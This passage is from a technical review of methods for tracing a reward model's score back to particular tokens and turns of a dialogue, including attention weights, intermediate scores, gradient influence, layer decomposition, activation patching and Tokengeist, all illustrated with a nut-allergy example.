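The shares would still be poor evidence of what moved the score. Attention weights are never negative, so every token gets a share with the same sign as the score. The allergy lowers the almond snack's score by 0.1, yet this method would give turn 1 a positive share of 1.9. The weights also don't reflect what the attended token contributes or whether w responds to it. By the last layer, the hidden state at "almonds" may contain information from turn 1, so attention to "almonds" can hide the influence of the allergy. Zang's measurements of attention across a dialogue have the same weaknesses.

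Chan and colleagues found that their attention-based shares made chatbot training faster and more stable. But Li, Li and colleagues (2024) later reported in *RED* that, on a question-answering task, these shares did worse than giving the whole reward at the end. They suspect that the attention weights did not reflect how the reward model had computed its score.

### Scores partway through a conversation

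RED gets its token rewards from the scores themselves. A causal reward model computes a hidden state at every token, so one can apply the readout at each of them. The reward for token t is the change in score when it arrives:

reward_t = r(x, y_≤t) − r(x, y_≤t−1),

where x is the prompt and y_≤t is the reply up to token t. The intermediate scores cancel when these changes are added, leaving the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. For a dialogue, one could take the score at the end of every turn and get a set of changes that explains the final score exactly.

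But the explanation can assign the change to the wrong turn. The penalty appears only when the assistant suggests almonds, so it counts towards turn 8, although it would not have occurred if the user hadn't mentioned the allergy in turn 1.

*LOTAPO* (2026) avoids this problem when training language models to search for information over several turns. It replaces one search turn with a fixed placeholder, keeps all the later turns, and measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes. An early search result can then get credit even if it became useful only later. The same comparison would work with a reward instead of the answer's probability, and would then amount to the turn ablation described earlier.

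#### Why an intermediate score may be meaningless

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss uses only the score at the final token. Training therefore pushes the hidden state at that token to encode a summary of quality along the readout direction w, but the loss doesn't require this at other tokens. A score computed in the middle of a reply may not reflect the quality of the text so far.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how often reward models picked the better of two replies from their first halves alone. Seven ordinary reward models were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At the final token, the same models were right 84% to 94% of the time. The first halves contained useful information, since a differently trained model was right 88.9% of the time using them.

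That model uses what Nikulkov calls temporally coherent reward modeling. The aim is for the score at each token to be the average final score that could be expected from that point:

r(x, y_≤k) = E[r(x, y) | x, y_≤k].

Two terms added to the Bradley–Terry loss encourage this:

lookahead = Σ_k (r_k − r_final)²

smoothness = Σ_k (r_k−1 − r_k)².

Here r_k is the score at token k. The lookahead term moves each intermediate score towards the final one. If half of the replies that share an opening end at a score of 2 and half at 0, the squared error is smallest when the score after that opening is their average, 1. The smoothness term moves each score towards the next one. In both terms, training adjusts only the earlier score, so that the final score doesn't drift towards worse predictions.

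| Base model | Final-token accuracy, ordinary | Final-token accuracy, coherent | Halfway accuracy, ordinary | Halfway accuracy, coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The method improved intermediate scores while barely worsening the final ones, as long as the added terms had small weights. Raising the lookahead weight to 1, a hundred times its usual value, reduced the Llama model's final-token accuracy to 72.8%.

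Nikulkov also gave the model a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct numbers followed, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout. Locating errors in general is harder. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of errors in worked maths solutions, a coherent model with eight billion parameters averaged 44.9 out of 100, while a much larger model trained on labels for individual steps averaged 78.3.

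The intermediate scores only approximate the expected final score, which depends on how replies in the training data usually continue. Nikulkov applied the added terms within single replies of up to 1,024 tokens, so those terms did not train the scores at the ends of earlier turns. With a coherent model, an experimenter could still record how far the score falls when the word "almonds" appears, then change the nut allergy in turn 1 to a pollen allergy and measure the fall again. A larger fall with the nut allergy would mean the model had connected the two turns at that point.

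### Estimating the influence of each token

Gradients offer a faster way to estimate what happens if a token is replaced. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, define the influence of token i as the change in reward when a neutral "null" token takes its place:

I_i = R(E) − R(E with e_i replaced by e_null).

E is the list of input vectors and e_i is the vector for token i. Computing this exactly requires a separate run for every token, or 6,000 runs for a 6,000-token conversation. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate it by the slope of the reward at the original input:

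I_i ≈ (gradient of R with respect to e_i) · (e_i − e_null).

One forward pass and one backward pass give the estimate for every token. Adding the values within turn 1 would give a rough influence for that turn. Subtracting the turn's influence on reply B's score from its influence on reply A's would estimate its effect on the choice between them.

The approximation assumes that the reward changes in a straight line between the original token and the null token. Replacing "nut" with something neutral is a large change, and the reward model may respond abruptly. The result also depends on the null token. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train language models on maths, and judged them by the trained model's average accuracy:

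| Token rewards | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none, only the reward for each step | 50.6% |
| influence, padding token as null | 53.8% |
| influence, average of all token vectors as null | 52.5% |
| influence, vector of zeros as null | 51.4% |
| influence, end-of-turn marker as null | 50.3% |

The token estimates were useless with the end-of-turn marker. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker signals that a reply is complete, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. They also found that using only the size of each influence worked better than keeping its sign. This is discouraging for anyone trying to learn whether turn 1 raised or lowered a score, although they think the cause may be an imbalance between positive and negative values.

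When a conversation mentions an allergy twice, replacing either mention alone may leave the score unchanged. Even exact replacement can therefore miss the allergy's effect on the score, just as deleting a single turn can.

### Splitting the score by layer, and patching

The methods above ask which part of the input matters. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, looks at which parts of the network produce the score. Each layer of a transformer adds the output of an attention block and of a feed-forward network, called an MLP, to the hidden state. The final hidden state is the sum of all these additions, so the score is a sum too:

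r = w · h_embed + Σ over layers (w · attn + w · mlp) + b,

where h_embed is the input vector of the last token. (Nadaf treats the normalisation before the readout as part of w.) Each term says how much one component adds along the direction that the readout uses.

Across about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench, the last three MLPs made some of the largest contributions in Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The model's margin between the two replies did not reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate objectives, the margin reached that point 64% to 78% of the way through. These depths are tentative because training fits w to the top layer, and applying it to lower layers raises the same problem as applying it at an intermediate token.

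A large contribution doesn't prove that a component is necessary. Activation patching tests this by copying a component's output from one run of the model into another and measuring how the score changes. Nadaf patched all 64 components on one pair each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, then compared the size of each component's effect with that of its contribution. The rank correlations averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM, so larger contributions did not predict larger effects. On the helpfulness pair, Skywork's last MLP contributed 5.60 to the score, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31.

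Nadaf explains the difference by redundancy: later components can compensate for a missing one, but nothing can replace the early layers. The patching method may be another reason. The two runs contained different replies, so copying the first MLP's output for the whole sequence put features of one text onto the words of another. A change of 30 points is nearly five times the average margin of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs, which suggests that the patch disrupted the model as well as transferring information. The exact correlations mean little with only three pairs per model, but they are still a good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause.

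#### A patching test for the allergy

The nut allergy example allows a cleaner experiment because two runs can differ by one word. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes *causal tracing*, which patches every layer and token position in turn to map the path that a fact takes through a language model. The same method could be applied to the almond snack.

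1. Score the conversation with "nut allergy" in turn 1, which gives 1.9.
2. Score it with "pollen allergy" instead, which gives 2.0.
3. Repeat the second run, but copy in the hidden state from the first run at one token and one layer.
4. Compute how much of the difference returns: (r_patched − 2.0) / (1.9 − 2.0).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other tokens and layers.

A patched score of 1.93 would mean that the patch had restored 70% of the allergy's effect. If patching "almonds" in a middle layer did this, information from turn 1 would have moved into the reply's tokens. If only patches at turn 1 and the final marker restored the effect, the marker probably attended to turn 1 directly. Repeating the patches for reply B would show the effect on the margin.

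The map would describe only this conversation and this change of word. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which uses patching to study how language models read code, cites earlier warnings that results can vary with the inputs, the components patched and the measure of success. A convincing study would need to test many restrictions, replies and placements.

### Following information from turn to turn

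No study appears to have traced a reward model's score back through the turns of a dialogue. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) produces similar output, assigning an importance to each utterance in a conversation between two agents. But these values come from a language model prompted to judge how much each utterance helped an agent reach its goal, so they don't show how a reward model arrived at a score.

The nearest existing method explains generated text. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) looks for the original sources of a claim that an assistant makes late in a conversation. In one example, an airline's assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim depends on the customer's stated health reason and a booking record, which the assistant had combined in an earlier message. An ordinary attribution method gave the highest score to the message just before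 the claim, a cancellation notice that doesn't mention insurance eligibility.

Tokengeist works backwards in steps:

1. It scores all earlier turns for their influence on the claim, using attention or another attribution method, and keeps the top three.
2. If one of these is a user message or system prompt, the search stops there.
3. If it is an assistant message, the method treats that message as the new target and repeats step 1.
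4. If it is the result of a tool, such as a database lookup, the method goes to the assistant message that called the tool and continues from there.

The search goes back at most eight steps. On 3,592 claims from conversations with tool-using assistants, it found 82–94% of the original sources, compared with 11–38% for the same kind of attribution without the repeated steps. Language models wrote the reference answers and people checked a sample, so the figures measure agreement with those annotations, not with the model's internal workings.

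To apply this to a reward model, an experimenter would replace the claim in step 1 with the difference between two replies' scores, and measure each turn's influence on it by ablation or gradients. Later steps could stay the same, because Tokengeist can trace a transcript using a model other than the one that wrote it.

Tokengeist could trace the score to a turn that the reward model did not use. For example, if the assistant repeats in turn 5 an allergy that the user mentioned in turn 1, Tokengeist would correctly trace that sentence to turn 1, even if the reward model used only turn 5. Only the first step of the search measures which turns the score depends on. The later steps trace how the information got into those turns.
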